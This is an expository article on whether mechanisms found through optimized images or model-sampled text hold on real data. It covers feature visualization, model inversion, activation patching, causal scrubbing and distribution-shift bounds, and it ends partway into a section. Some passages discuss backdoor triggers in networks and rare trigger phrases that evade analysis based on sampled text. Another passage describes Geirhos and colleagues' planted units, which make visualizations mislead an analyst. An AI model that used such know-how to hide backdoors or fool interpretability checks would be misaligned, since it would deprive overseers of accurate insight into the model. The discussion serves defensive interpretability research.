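# Whether mechanisms found on model-synthesized inputs hold on real data

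## Background: studying a network with inputs it helped to make

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output from its input. Its basic method is to feed the network inputs, record the numbers that its internal parts compute, and look for patterns. The inputs can come from the network's training data or, in part, from the network itself. For example, a researcher may search for the image that most strongly activates some internal part, or have a language model write text and then study the model on that text. The patterns found with such inputs may or may not be what the network relies on when it processes ordinary photographs and prose.

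The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel had to find these by trying out images, but researchers can compute them from scratch for an artificial network, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

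### Units, features, circuits and backdoors

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. In the simplest kind of layer, one neuron computes u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter (a "channel") produces a grid of activations, which researchers often average into one number. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that the literature uses "unit" for both a single neuron and a single convolutional channel.

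A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur texture or the fact that a sentence is in French. Many units do not stand for a single feature. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a unit in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. They suggest treating a layer's activations as coordinates in a space, with each unit as one axis. A feature can then be any direction in that space, including one that mixes many units. Much later work therefore fits a sparse dictionary to the activations. This is a large set of directions, usually learned by a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, in which only a few directions add up to each activation.

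A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behavior. A backdoor is a behavior that somebody planted during training. The network works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern or phrase, called the implanted trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. For example, a road sign classifier might label any sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Features, circuits and backdoors all count as mechanisms when they help produce a network's outputs.

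The mechanisms a network uses depend on its inputs. A data distribution specifies how likely each input is. In the distribution behind ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs used to train many image classifiers, photographs of dogs on grass are common, unlike photographs of dogs on the moon. Real data are inputs drawn from the distribution that supplied the training set, or from the one that supplies the network's inputs once people use it. These distributions can differ, so a mechanism might matter on one and be inactive on the other.

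### Why researchers leave the training data aside

Researchers often have to use synthesized inputs because they cannot get the network's training data. The developers of the LLaMA language models, for example, do not disclose what they trained on (Cho, Oh and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE*, 2025), so outside researchers have to guess at or approximate the distribution of the text. In *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), Yin, Molchanov and colleagues give further reasons for image networks. Training sets can contain millions or even billions of images, which makes them hard to store and transfer. A company may also release a model but withhold the data to protect its users' privacy, for security, or because the data is a competitive asset.

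Some researchers would choose synthesized inputs even if they had the full training set. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks of instead running a large image collection through the network and looking at the images that activate a unit most. Researchers must test every unit on the whole collection, which may lack the most informative images because the space of possible images is vast. The images they find are also ambiguous. If a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, researchers cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. They also commonly look at only the nine most activating images, which may all be of one type even when the unit responds to several.

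The ambiguity is the most interesting of these complaints because more data would not remove it. Birds and branches tend to appear together in photographs, but an optimized image need not include both. If it shows only a bird, that is some evidence that the branch was incidental. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimized images is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with the cause. They add that optimization is flexible. A researcher can use it to find out how an image would have to change for a second unit to fire as well, which may not be possible with a fixed set of photographs.

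*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists lower computational demands among the advantages of synthesis over searching a dataset. This is plausible for a picture of one unit, but less clear when synthesized images replace a dataset. Yin and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU-hours to synthesize 215,000 images at ordinary resolution, though a coarse-to-fine scheme cut this by a factor of ten.

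Contrary to the usual assumption about real data, Cho and colleagues argue that a language model's own text is safer to use than text scraped from the web, because it reflects what the model has absorbed. They say web text may include material that the model never learned to handle, either because it was absent from training or because it is too complex for the model. A sparse dictionary fitted on such text could then pick up patterns that belong to the dataset and misrepresent the model.

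### Activation maximization

The oldest of the methods is to search for an input that makes a chosen activation as large as possible. Write a(x) for the activation of some unit when the network receives image x. The search looks for

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look wrong. Leaving R out for the moment, the procedure runs as follows. It begins with an image of random noise. It computes the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which tells how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation. Then it repeats. The arithmetic is almost the same as in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 such steps for each of their images. There is no guarantee of finding the true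 maximum, only some local peak.

The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel, an entire layer, or the score for an output class, and the choice affects what the image means. An image optimized for the class "hartebeest" will tend to raise the score for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what distinguishes hartebeests. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues describe maximizing the unit's activation relative to the others in its layer. But Olah and colleagues observe that the easiest way to increase a relative objective such as class probability is often to make the rival classes less likely. In their experience, maximizing the raw class score gave better images.

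Without a penalty, the method mostly fails, typically producing high-frequency noise that a human cannot recognize but that the network confidently classifies as, for example, a bell pepper. Researchers call these fooling images. If the search starts from a photograph, it easily ends at an adversarial example, such as an almost invisibly altered picture of a school bus that the network labels an ostrich. The architecture is part of the cause, because layers that skip across the image in strides leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that the search follows.

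So practically everyone adds a penalty, or some other constraint that does the same job. The common ones work like this:

- A penalty on extreme pixel values keeps colors within a plausible range.
- Total variation sums the differences between neighboring pixels, so penalizing it smooths the image. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges.
- Random shifting, rotating and rescaling before each step favors patterns that still activate the unit after a small transformation, which most noise patterns do not.
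- A learned prior confines the search to images that another network, trained on real pictures, is able to draw.

The simpler penalties in this list only make images locally plausible. An image optimized for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered shiny green fragments and no whole pepper. That could mean the network never learned the overall shape, or only that it is easier for a pixel-by-pixel search to add another fragment than to assemble one pepper. Learned priors give far more coherent pictures, but they make it hard to tell which parts of the picture reflect the studied unit and which come from the prior.

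Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search, which produces adversarial noise, to picking examples from the dataset, which leaves the bird-and-branch problem unsolved. Every penalty makes the inputs more realistic by bringing back some of the correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network. No setting is neutral, so two researchers who study the same unit under different penalties can get different pictures.

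Even with penalties, these inputs produce activations well outside the natural range. The appendix of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compares optimized images for units in Inception V1, an image classifier, with the photographs that activated each unit most strongly out of 50,000 from ImageNet. The optimized images almost always produced activations about ten times as large. Stopping the search early, at the level the photographs reach, gave images that looked no more natural, had little contrast, and hardly resembled meaningful features.

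### Model inversion

Unlike activation maximization, which searches for one extreme input, model inversion aims to produce something closer to a replacement for the training set, such as many images of volcanoes that resemble those the network was trained on. The name comes from computer security, where researchers first showed that an attacker could reconstruct images of a class from a trained network by gradient descent on the input. The search again minimizes a sum of two terms: a classification loss L(x, y), which is small when the network assigns image x to class y, and a penalty R(x), which keeps the image realistic.

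The results depend heavily on the realism term. DeepDream, a popular earlier method, used only the pixel-level penalties described above. DeepInversion, the method of Yin and colleagues, adds information stored in the batch-normalization layers that many image classifiers contain. These layers stabilize training by shifting and rescaling each channel's activations according to their mean and variance over the current batch of images. They also keep running averages of those means and variances for use after training, so anyone who downloads the network gets a layer-by-layer summary of how the training data activated it.

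DeepInversion uses the summary as a target. Let mₗ and vₗ be the stored means and variances at layer l, and let μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) be the means and variances that a batch of synthesized images x produces there. The added penalty is

Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x) − vₗ‖

which is zero when the synthesized batch matches the stored averages at every layer. Minimizing it rules out most fooling images, since noise that excites the right output class will usually leave the layers below with the wrong statistics.

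Yin and colleagues used DeepDream and DeepInversion to synthesize images from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and gave the images to four other ImageNet networks. Those networks assigned DeepDream's images to the intended class between 7% and 28% of the time, and DeepInversion's between 80% and 94%. The content of DeepInversion's images was therefore not specific to ResNet-50, although all five networks had learned from the same photographs and may share some quirks.

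A harder test is whether the images can replace real ones in training. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce an existing network's outputs. A new network distilled with 140,000 DeepInversion images and no photographs reached 73.8% accuracy on real ImageNet pictures, against 77.3% for the original network, but this took a longer training run with extra augmentation. At the standard training length, the synthesized images were a worse substitute for the training data than 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, an unrelated collection. The synthesized images gave 68.0% accuracy, against 72.3% for the MS COCO photographs and 76.1% for real ImageNet images.

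Inverted images thus fall near the stored averages of real data, but this is a limited constraint. The statistics describe each channel separately, so they do not directly constrain which channels are active together, and they apply to a batch rather than to each image in it. Using only a mean and a variance amounts to assuming that activations follow a bell curve. *VITAL* (2025), a later method for visualizing units, reports that activations do not consistently follow one and matches their whole distribution instead. However, it takes that distribution from real reference images, which a researcher without data lacks.

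DeepInversion's images also lack variety, tending to share colors and backgrounds, such as plain green for grass and plain blue for ocean. Yin and colleagues offer two explanations but did not establish which is right. The network may have kept only what it needs to tell classes apart, which would make the simplified backgrounds a finding about the network. Or the sameness may be a side effect of the method, which starts every search with the same kind of random noise. A variant of the method reduced the problem by favoring images on which the original network and the partly trained new one disagree, so that each round covers regions the earlier images missed.

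### Sampling text from a language model

Gradient search is awkward for text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed in small steps. A language model can instead generate text by sampling. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Cho and colleagues begin with only the start-of-text marker, so the model's own probabilities determine everything that follows. The result is a sampled input, which, unlike an optimized one, is not made to increase a chosen activation.

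The main control is the temperature t. If the model gives token i a raw score uᵢ, its probability of being drawn is

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At temperature t = 1, tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Lowering t below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and rare ones rarer, while raising it above 1 flattens the distribution. Many systems also truncate the distribution, drawing only from the k most probable tokens or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold. Truncation removes the rare tokens at each step, which suits a chatbot but is a poor choice for studying how a model treats unusual text.

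*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compares sampling settings and finds that text sampled at t = 1 is close to human text by the usual vocabulary measures. Sampled text goes wrong in the rare cases, which are hard to study because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell got around this by building a language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained fresh models on a million sequences from it and compared the probabilities these models assigned to new sequences with the true ones.

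The new models gave too little probability to sequences that belonged to the language, and the shortfall grew as the sequences became rarer. The missing probability went to ill-formed strings, which LeBrun and colleagues had made by perturbing good ones, and not to the common sequences. More training data weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The conditions were favorable, since some of the tested models had the same architecture as the model that defined the language. But the models were small by present standards, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a current system.

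This finding resolves an apparent contradiction with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which reported the opposite problem. The paper found that unrestricted sampling from a larger GPT-2 draws too many unlikely tokens, because tens of thousands of individually improbable candidates together receive too much probability. The text then drifts into incoherence. Both findings can be true because the model assigns too much probability to rare continuations that make no sense and too little to rare ones that do.

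Raising the temperature does not fix this. The language model OLMo has a public training set, so its samples can be compared directly with the text it learned from. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the samples are less diverse. A temperature of about 1.9 brought their entropy (a measure of spread) up to the level of the training data, but the text at that setting matched real continuations less well and scored as less plausible under an independent language model.

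The problem is easy to miss because common words dominate most summary measures. *GRAFT* (2026) reports an extreme case in a family of continuous diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining numerical vectors instead of drawing one word at a time. In their unprompted samples, common words occurred at about the human rate, rare words were scarce, and non-word strings appeared about twice as often as in human text. The entropy of word frequencies nevertheless looked normal. *GRAFT* attributes the collapse to the lack of a word-by-word sampling step, so its numbers should not be applied to ordinary language models. But text sampled from an ordinary model can also pass a check on overall diversity while containing too few rare words.

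Sampled text resembles the training text, but it has fewer rare, sensible cases and some added nonsense. As a rough indication of coverage, Cho and colleagues found that about 6.6% of the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B never appeared in 121 million tokens sampled from the model. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-2 Small, which has a much smaller vocabulary, in a slightly smaller sample. Some tokens would also be missing from real text of the same length, so these percentages don't measure how much sampling alone loses.

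### Synthetic inputs from other sources

"Synthetic data" is a broader term than "synthesized input" because it includes artificial data that the studied network did not help to make. For example, researchers who look for circuits in language models often write prompts from a template, a fixed sentence frame in which they swap names or numbers. The peculiarities of these prompts come from the researcher, who decides in advance which variation is relevant. Text from a different language model and pictures from a separate image generator are also synthetic, and they have the gaps and recurring patterns of the model that made them. Yin and colleagues tested pictures from one such generator, BigGAN, as an alternative to their own. All of these are useful for comparison because they help separate the effect of artificial data in general from the effect of data that the studied network shaped.

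Images found by searching through a learned prior are a borderline case, because a separate network, the generator, produces them. They still count as optimized inputs, since the search follows the studied unit's activation, though some of their content comes from the generator. A recovered trigger, which an analyst reconstructs by searching for whatever flips a suspect network's output, is an optimized input without that reservation.

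### Artifacts and omissions

A study that relies on synthesized inputs can find a mechanism that doesn't operate on real data, which is an artifact, or miss one that does, which is an omission. These errors are independent, so a single study can make both. Whether a mechanism counts as operating on real data depends on whether the standard is being active, affecting the output or explaining the output.

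Geirhos and colleagues intentionally created an artifact of this kind. They added "silent" units to one layer of a ResNet-50, each with a threshold so high that no natural image could activate it. Optimized images cleared the threshold easily because they drive activations far above the natural range. The silent units then controlled the optimization, and all 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same picture, which Geirhos and colleagues had chosen. The network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. An analyst who trusted the pictures would have been wrong about how the layer responds to photographs. Because the network was deliberately altered, the result shows that such artifacts are possible but not how often they arise in unaltered networks.

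A few real inputs are often enough to expose an artifact, because a researcher can check whether the supposed mechanism ever becomes active on them. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the synthesized inputs shows what they lack, and a researcher who has no other data may never notice.

Optimized images omit things because the search is narrow. Many units respond to several distinct kinds of thing, yet searches that start from different random images often converge on similar results. For the unit that responds to animal faces and car bodies, Olah and colleagues saw the cars only after adding a term that forces several images to differ from one another. Sampled text omits things because it rarely contains what the model rarely writes. Backdoors are probably the worst case, since the trigger might be a phrase that occurs in only a few hundred training documents out of billions.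 Text sampled from the start marker may well never contain that phrase, and the mechanism behind the backdoor would then never activate during the analysis.

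## What it means for a mechanism to hold on real data

A researcher who finds a mechanism on synthesized inputs and says that it holds on real data could be making any of four claims:

1. The component is active on real inputs, meaning that its activation differs from one real input to another.
2. It has the same causal effect there. Changing it while the network processes a real input changes the output as it did on the synthesized inputs.
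3. It accounts for the behavior across real inputs. A description of the network that includes this mechanism and treats everything else as irrelevant predicts most of what the network does.
4. It is the mechanism that training on the real data produced. The training examples shaped the weights behind it, and the description names the property those weights respond to, as opposed to one that merely accompanies it.

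Each claim asks for more than the one before it, and each can be true while the next is false.

### Where the claims come apart

A component can be active without affecting the model's output. The MLP layers in a language model compute a list of hidden activations and multiply it by a matrix W_out before passing the result on. W_out maps some directions in the hidden activations to zero. The activation along such a direction may differ between a sentence about Paris and one about Rome, but that difference never reaches the rest of the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call these directions causally disconnected. A component can also be active on both synthesized and real inputs but affect the output on only one of them. For example, if a later unit fires only when it receives more than 2, and the component reaches 3 on optimized images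 but at most 1 on photographs, then no photograph will activate the later unit.

The usual test for a causal effect is activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the city. Both prompts can come from real data, but the patched activation may be one that no real prompt produces. This is a particular danger when the patch changes only one direction v in the activation space. Let act_B be the activation on the Colosseum prompt, and let p_A and p_B be the positions of the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations along v. The patch replaces act_B with

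act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Suppose the space has two axes. The disconnected axis is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but has no effect on the output. The dormant axis could change the answer, but is 0 for both prompts. The prompts differ by √2 along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, so patching along v moves the Colosseum activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This sets the dormant axis to 1, a value it has for neither prompt, and the answer changes. The researcher would conclude that v carries the city, although the model used neither axis on the original prompts.

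Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They concede that the mathematics is also consistent with the layer containing two working pathways that normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

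A component may affect a model's behavior on real data yet explain little of it. One example is induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" they predict B. The simple account of induction involves two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head marks each token with the token before it. The other finds a position whose mark matches the current token and predicts the token there. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a report from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested this account in a two-layer language model, using web text selected because induction tends to help there. The simple account recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a revised one recovered 86%. Among other changes, the revision let the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

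It is hard to know how good 86% is. One of the method's developers later commented on the report that they were confused about how to interpret such numbers. They found it plausible that the explanations were already good enough for AI alignment work, but also that they were too incomplete to be useful for it. But the first figure is low enough to show that the simple account left out a good deal.

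Finally, an account can fit all the real data and still identify the wrong property. Suppose that every French sentence in a dataset opens with a particular quotation mark and that no other sentence does. No test that uses only this dataset can distinguish a feature that responds to the quotation mark from one that responds to French, a limit that Redwood Research acknowledges for its own method. Synthesized inputs are better evidence in this case, since a researcher can construct a non-French sentence that opens with the quotation mark. The same argument supports optimizing an image of a bird without its branch.

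### A weight that real data never uses

The disagreement over what counts as a mechanism is clearest in a small example. A unit computes ReLU(a + 3b), where a and b are features of the input and b is 0 on all real data. Inputs are restricted to length 1, so a² + b² = 1, because otherwise the activation could grow without limit.

Among inputs of length 1, the activation is largest when (a, b) points in the same direction as the weights (1, 3), at a = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 and b = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95. The activation there is √10 ≈ 3.16, and b contributes about 2.85 of it, or 90%. On real data the unit computes ReLU(a), so b contributes nothing and the largest activation at length 1 is 1. An analyst would call the unit a detector for b based on the optimized input, but a detector for a based on real data. The optimized input correctly shows where the unit peaks, but that doesn't determine how the unit behaves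 on other inputs.

One view is that b is part of the unit's mechanism because it is in the weights, and the unit would respond strongly to any input that contained it. Such an input might appear when people use the network for something new, or an attacker might construct one. This view suits a security analyst, since a backdoor is a response to something that ordinary data doesn't contain.

The other view is that b is not part of the mechanism, because no real input uses it and setting its weight to zero would leave every real output unchanged. Networks also respond to many patterns that never occur in real data, as fooling images show, and an explanation that had to include them all would be little help in understanding what the network does with photographs. The silent units that Geirhos and colleagues added to a ResNet-50 are an extreme version of b, because they dominated the optimized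 images but had no effect on accuracy.

The origin of the weight complicates both verdicts. In ordinary gradient training, each update to the weight on b is proportional to b. If b was 0 for every training example, these updates never changed the weight. The 3 would then be left over from the network's random starting values, and the claim about what training produced would be false for b, as would the claim about activity. (Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually remove the 3.) But if b appeared in training and is missing only from the data the network meets in use, as with a poisoned training set, then training may well have produced the 3. In a deep network, b is also the output of earlier layers, so it could have been nonzero early in training and zero later.

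Most of the dispute disappears once the analyst says which data they mean. The mechanism is an artifact with respect to data on which b stays at 0, but not with respect to data that includes inputs where b is active and affects the output. Which inputs the analyst has reason to care about is a practical question that can't be settled by examining the weights.

### The choice of inputs in formal tests

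Formal tests of whether an explanation is right also require someone to specify the inputs. In causal scrubbing, the researcher hypothesizes which parts of the network matter for a behavior on a stated dataset D, and what property of the input each of those parts represents. The procedure picks an input from D and works backward from the output, replacing activations. If a part is supposedly irrelevant, its new activation comes from another random input in D, and if it supposedly represents some property, the new activation comes from a random input with the same value of that property. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

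Redwood Research prefers this to the common practice of setting activations to zero or to their average, which may put the network in a state it would never otherwise be in. Drawing replacements from D avoids many such states, but it makes the result depend on D. Suppose the hypothesis is that b is irrelevant to the unit above. If D is real data, the procedure replaces 0 with 0, and the hypothesis passes. If D mixes real inputs with the optimized one, a replacement can lower the activation from 3.16 to 0.32, and the hypothesis fails. If D contained only the optimized input, the test would be useless, because every replacement would insert the value already there and every hypothesis would pass. Searches that keep converging on similar images produce datasets close to this last case.

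Real data can also be too sparse for the test. Testing some hypotheses requires swapping an input for another with the same property, and D may not contain one. Redwood Research gives the example of a passage with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular last name at three others, which probably occurs only once in web text. A generator that could produce matching passages would solve this problem, but the test would no longer use only real data.

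*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general framework for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it. The researcher matches parts of the network to variables in the algorithm, makes corresponding changes to both, and checks whether they still agree. The exact version requires agreement for every change under consideration. No interesting description of a trained network is likely to pass that test, so the framework also has a graded version, which averages the disagreement over changes drawn from a probability distribution P that the researcher must supply.

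The choice of P can decide the result. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two whole numbers and a simplification that rounds both numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. The error is the difference between the simplification's result and the true sum rounded down in the same way. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, because 45 of the 100 pairs add up to ten or more, and each of those causes an error of 10. If the program received only multiples of ten, the average error would be 0.

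The framework's standard construction sensibly excludes some artificial activation settings, because an internal value has a counterpart in the algorithm only if some input to the network produces it. But that input can be anything the input variables can represent. For an image network, this includes noise and optimized images unless the researcher restricts the inputs to photographs.

The results of circuit tests also depend on the inputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies these tests to six published circuits. For the small unit above, a circuit without the connection to b preserves all behavior on real data, and adding the connection would make it no longer minimal. On the optimized input, the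 circuit without the connection would lose 90% of the activation.

### The argument from similar inputs

None of this rules out learning about real data from synthesized inputs. If the two are similar enough, a description that works on one should work on the other. The argument can be made exact. Let q be the distribution of synthesized inputs and p the distribution of real ones, and let e(x) be the error of the description on input x, for example the difference between what it predicts and what the network does. The argument has these premises:

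- The average error under q is small. Researchers can measure this without any real data by generating inputs and running the network on them, as long as they use fresh inputs that played no part in choosing the description.
- The error is never negative, so a mistake on one input can't cancel a mistake on another.
- There is a number C such that p(x) ≤ C·q(x) for every input x. No input is more than C times as likely in real data as among the synthesized inputs.

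It follows that

Σ p(x)e(x) ≤ C · Σ q(x)e(x)

so the average error on real data is at most C times the average error on synthesized inputs. With an error of 1% and C = 5, the error on real data is at most 5%.

The premise about C is hard to satisfy. For a handful of optimized images, no finite C exists, because almost every photograph has zero probability under q. Text sampled from a language model at temperature 1 is better in principle, because the model gives every token some probability, but the ratios of real to model probability multiply across tokens. Even if each token's ratio is at most 1.1, C can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, for a passage of 100 tokens. Truncated sampling is worse because it gives some tokens zero probability, and a single such token in a real passage makes C infinite.

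A weaker premise is enough if the analyst can tolerate some error. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) study when a classifier learned from one distribution works on another. In their first result, ρ is the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability in testing, counting only events that make up at least a fraction ε of the test data. The number of training examples needed to keep the error at or below ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ. For a mechanism studied on synthesized inputs, ρ = 0.1 would mean about ten times as many inputs as a study on real data. But if an event that makes up at least a fraction ε of real inputs never occurs in the synthesized ones, ρ is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies. Aaronson and colleagues say that this rules out most of the practical cases they care about.

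Another bound uses the total distance between the distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For errors between 0 and 1, the average errors under p and q differ by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality then gives

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over real inputs. For text, KL is the sum of the gaps at each token, so it grows with length.

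Suppose the gap is 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). For the first 10 tokens, KL is 0.5 and the bound is √(0.5/2) = 0.5, so a description with a 2% error on sampled text could have an error of up to 52% on real text. From 40 tokens on, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer limits the error, which can never exceed 1. The 0.05 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true probabilities of English text.

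Studying a short window late in a sampled text does not get around this. The bound of 0.5 applies to the first 10 tokens of a text, but tokens 991 to 1,000 depend on the 990 tokens that the model wrote before them, and any drift in those tokens affects the window. The only bound this method gives for the window is therefore the bound for all 1,000 tokens, which is uninformative. A researcher who has real text could begin with 990 tokens of it and sample only the next 10, and the bound would again be 0.5.

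A mechanism may still transfer when the bound is too loose to be informative. These inequalities allow for the worst possible error, which is concentrated exactly where real text is more likely than sampled text. Actual errors may well be spread more evenly. But at least for passages longer than a few dozen tokens, we can't conclude that a mechanism found on samples must hold on real text just because the samples look like real text.

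### Rare features

Averages can also hide large differences in how often rare features fire, even when the bounds are tight. Suppose a feature fires once per million tokens of real text but once per 100 million tokens of sampled text. An analyst would see it about 100 times in 100 million tokens of real text, but would need about 10 billion sampled tokens to see it as often. If its occurrences are independent, a sample of 100 million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it at all.

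The hundredfold shortage hardly affects the total variation distance, because it changes the probability of the feature at a given token by less than one in a million. A description that got the feature wrong every time would also have an average error of only about one in a million on real text. So the two distributions can be close, and the description accurate on average, even though the synthesized inputs omit a mechanism that real data would reveal. This omission is harmless for predicting typical outputs, but it would keep an analyst from finding a backdoor or some other rare behavior. The numbers here are hypothetical, but LeBrun and colleagues found an error in the same direction.

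### Matching only the features in use

The bounds so far compare whole inputs, including parts that have nothing to do with the mechanism. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate why this is too strict with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on pictures where that pixel is yellow. No test picture could have occurred in training, so the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is 1, the maximum, even though nobody seriously expects the classifier to fail.

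They explain this with sparsity, the idea that a good hypothesis depends on few features. Let f be the true function and h a hypothesis that fits every training example, each depending on at most k of n available features. Let A be the set of features that f uses together with those that h uses. Given enough training examples, with high probability every such h has an error of at most ε on any test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change arbitrarily. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of examples required is

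(d + k log n)/ε

where d measures how flexible the permitted functions of k features are. The k log n term is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is modest. For 10 features out of a million it is about 138.

Both f and h depend only on features in A, so those features determine whether f and h agree on a given input. If the features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, f and h disagree equally often in both, so the error carries over.

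The condition has to include the features that h uses, even if f ignores them. Suppose f is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The hypothesis h = x₁ XOR x₂, which flips the answer when x₂ is 1, fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 in testing, h is always wrong, although the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

To apply the theorem to interpretability, let f be what the studied component computes and h the analyst's description of it. Synthesized inputs replace the training data, and real data replaces the test data. The analyst can get the correct value of f on any synthesized input by running the network, so one of the theorem's assumptions is easy to satisfy. It is less certain that f is sparse. A single feature may depend on few others, but the output of a whole network probably depends on many.

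A relaxed version of the theorem requires the distributions to overlap rather than be equal, using the ratio ρ on the features in A alone. Combinations of these features' values that occur in real data must also occur reasonably often in the synthesized inputs, which may include other combinations as well. For the unit ReLU(a + 3b), some synthesized inputs can have b at 0.95 as long as enough others have b at 0 and a realistic range of a. A single optimized input doesn't meet this requirement, but a broad mixture of synthesized inputs might.

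Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that every part of an accurate description of a component is active on real data. Suppose an analyst studies such a mixture and arrives at exactly ReLU(a + 3b). This formula is correct for every input, so it transfers perfectly, but it doesn't show that b is always 0 on real data. The claim that a mechanism is active therefore needs separate evidence for each part.

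Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for directions in the input space instead of separate coordinates, which matters because features in neural networks are usually directions that mix many units. In this version, f and h depend on only a few directions, and the distributions have to match only along those. Finding the right directions requires more examples, and for many natural classes of functions the number grows in proportion to n instead of its logarithm.

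Without real data, an analyst can check only part of the theorem's premise. They know which features their own description uses. They can look for features the component uses by changing inputs and watching its activation, but they can't easily show that they have found them all. For example, a component with a backdoor may depend on a phrase that nobody thought to try. To know how often the relevant features occur together in real data, the analyst needs that data, or at least some record of it.

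The averages stored in an image network's batch-normalization layers are such a record, but they leave out the joint distribution, which the theorem concerns. For example, suppose fur and grass each appear in half of all inputs, both real and synthesized, but always appear together in the synthesized images and are independent in photographs. The averages match, but a quarter of the photographs have fur without grass and another quarter have grass without fur. A description with one feature substituted for the other would be right on every synthesized image and wrong on half of the photographs.

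The version of the theorem for imperfect descriptions has the same problem. If no permitted description fits exactly, the bound on the real error becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any permitted description achieves on the training distribution, r is the required overlap, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single description achieves on both distributions. Nobody can compute λ from the training distribution alone.

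Checking the premise is difficult even when both datasets are available. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on records from Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% when the models could use about 100 features and fell to 77.3% when they could use about 700, while accuracy on unseen records from California stayed near 87.6%. The models with more features relied on some features whose distributions differed more between the states. This fits the theory, but Aaronson and colleagues note that it doesn't verify the theorem's condition, because they compared the features one at a time and don't know which ones the true function uses. An analyst who has only synthesized inputs can't make even this comparison, and has to assume that the relevant features overlap.

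## What optimized images reveal about single units

Single units in image networks are the easiest place to test whether synthesized and real inputs engage the same features. ImageNet is public, so researchers can compare a unit's responses to optimized images with its responses to photographs.

### The argument that optimization isolates causes

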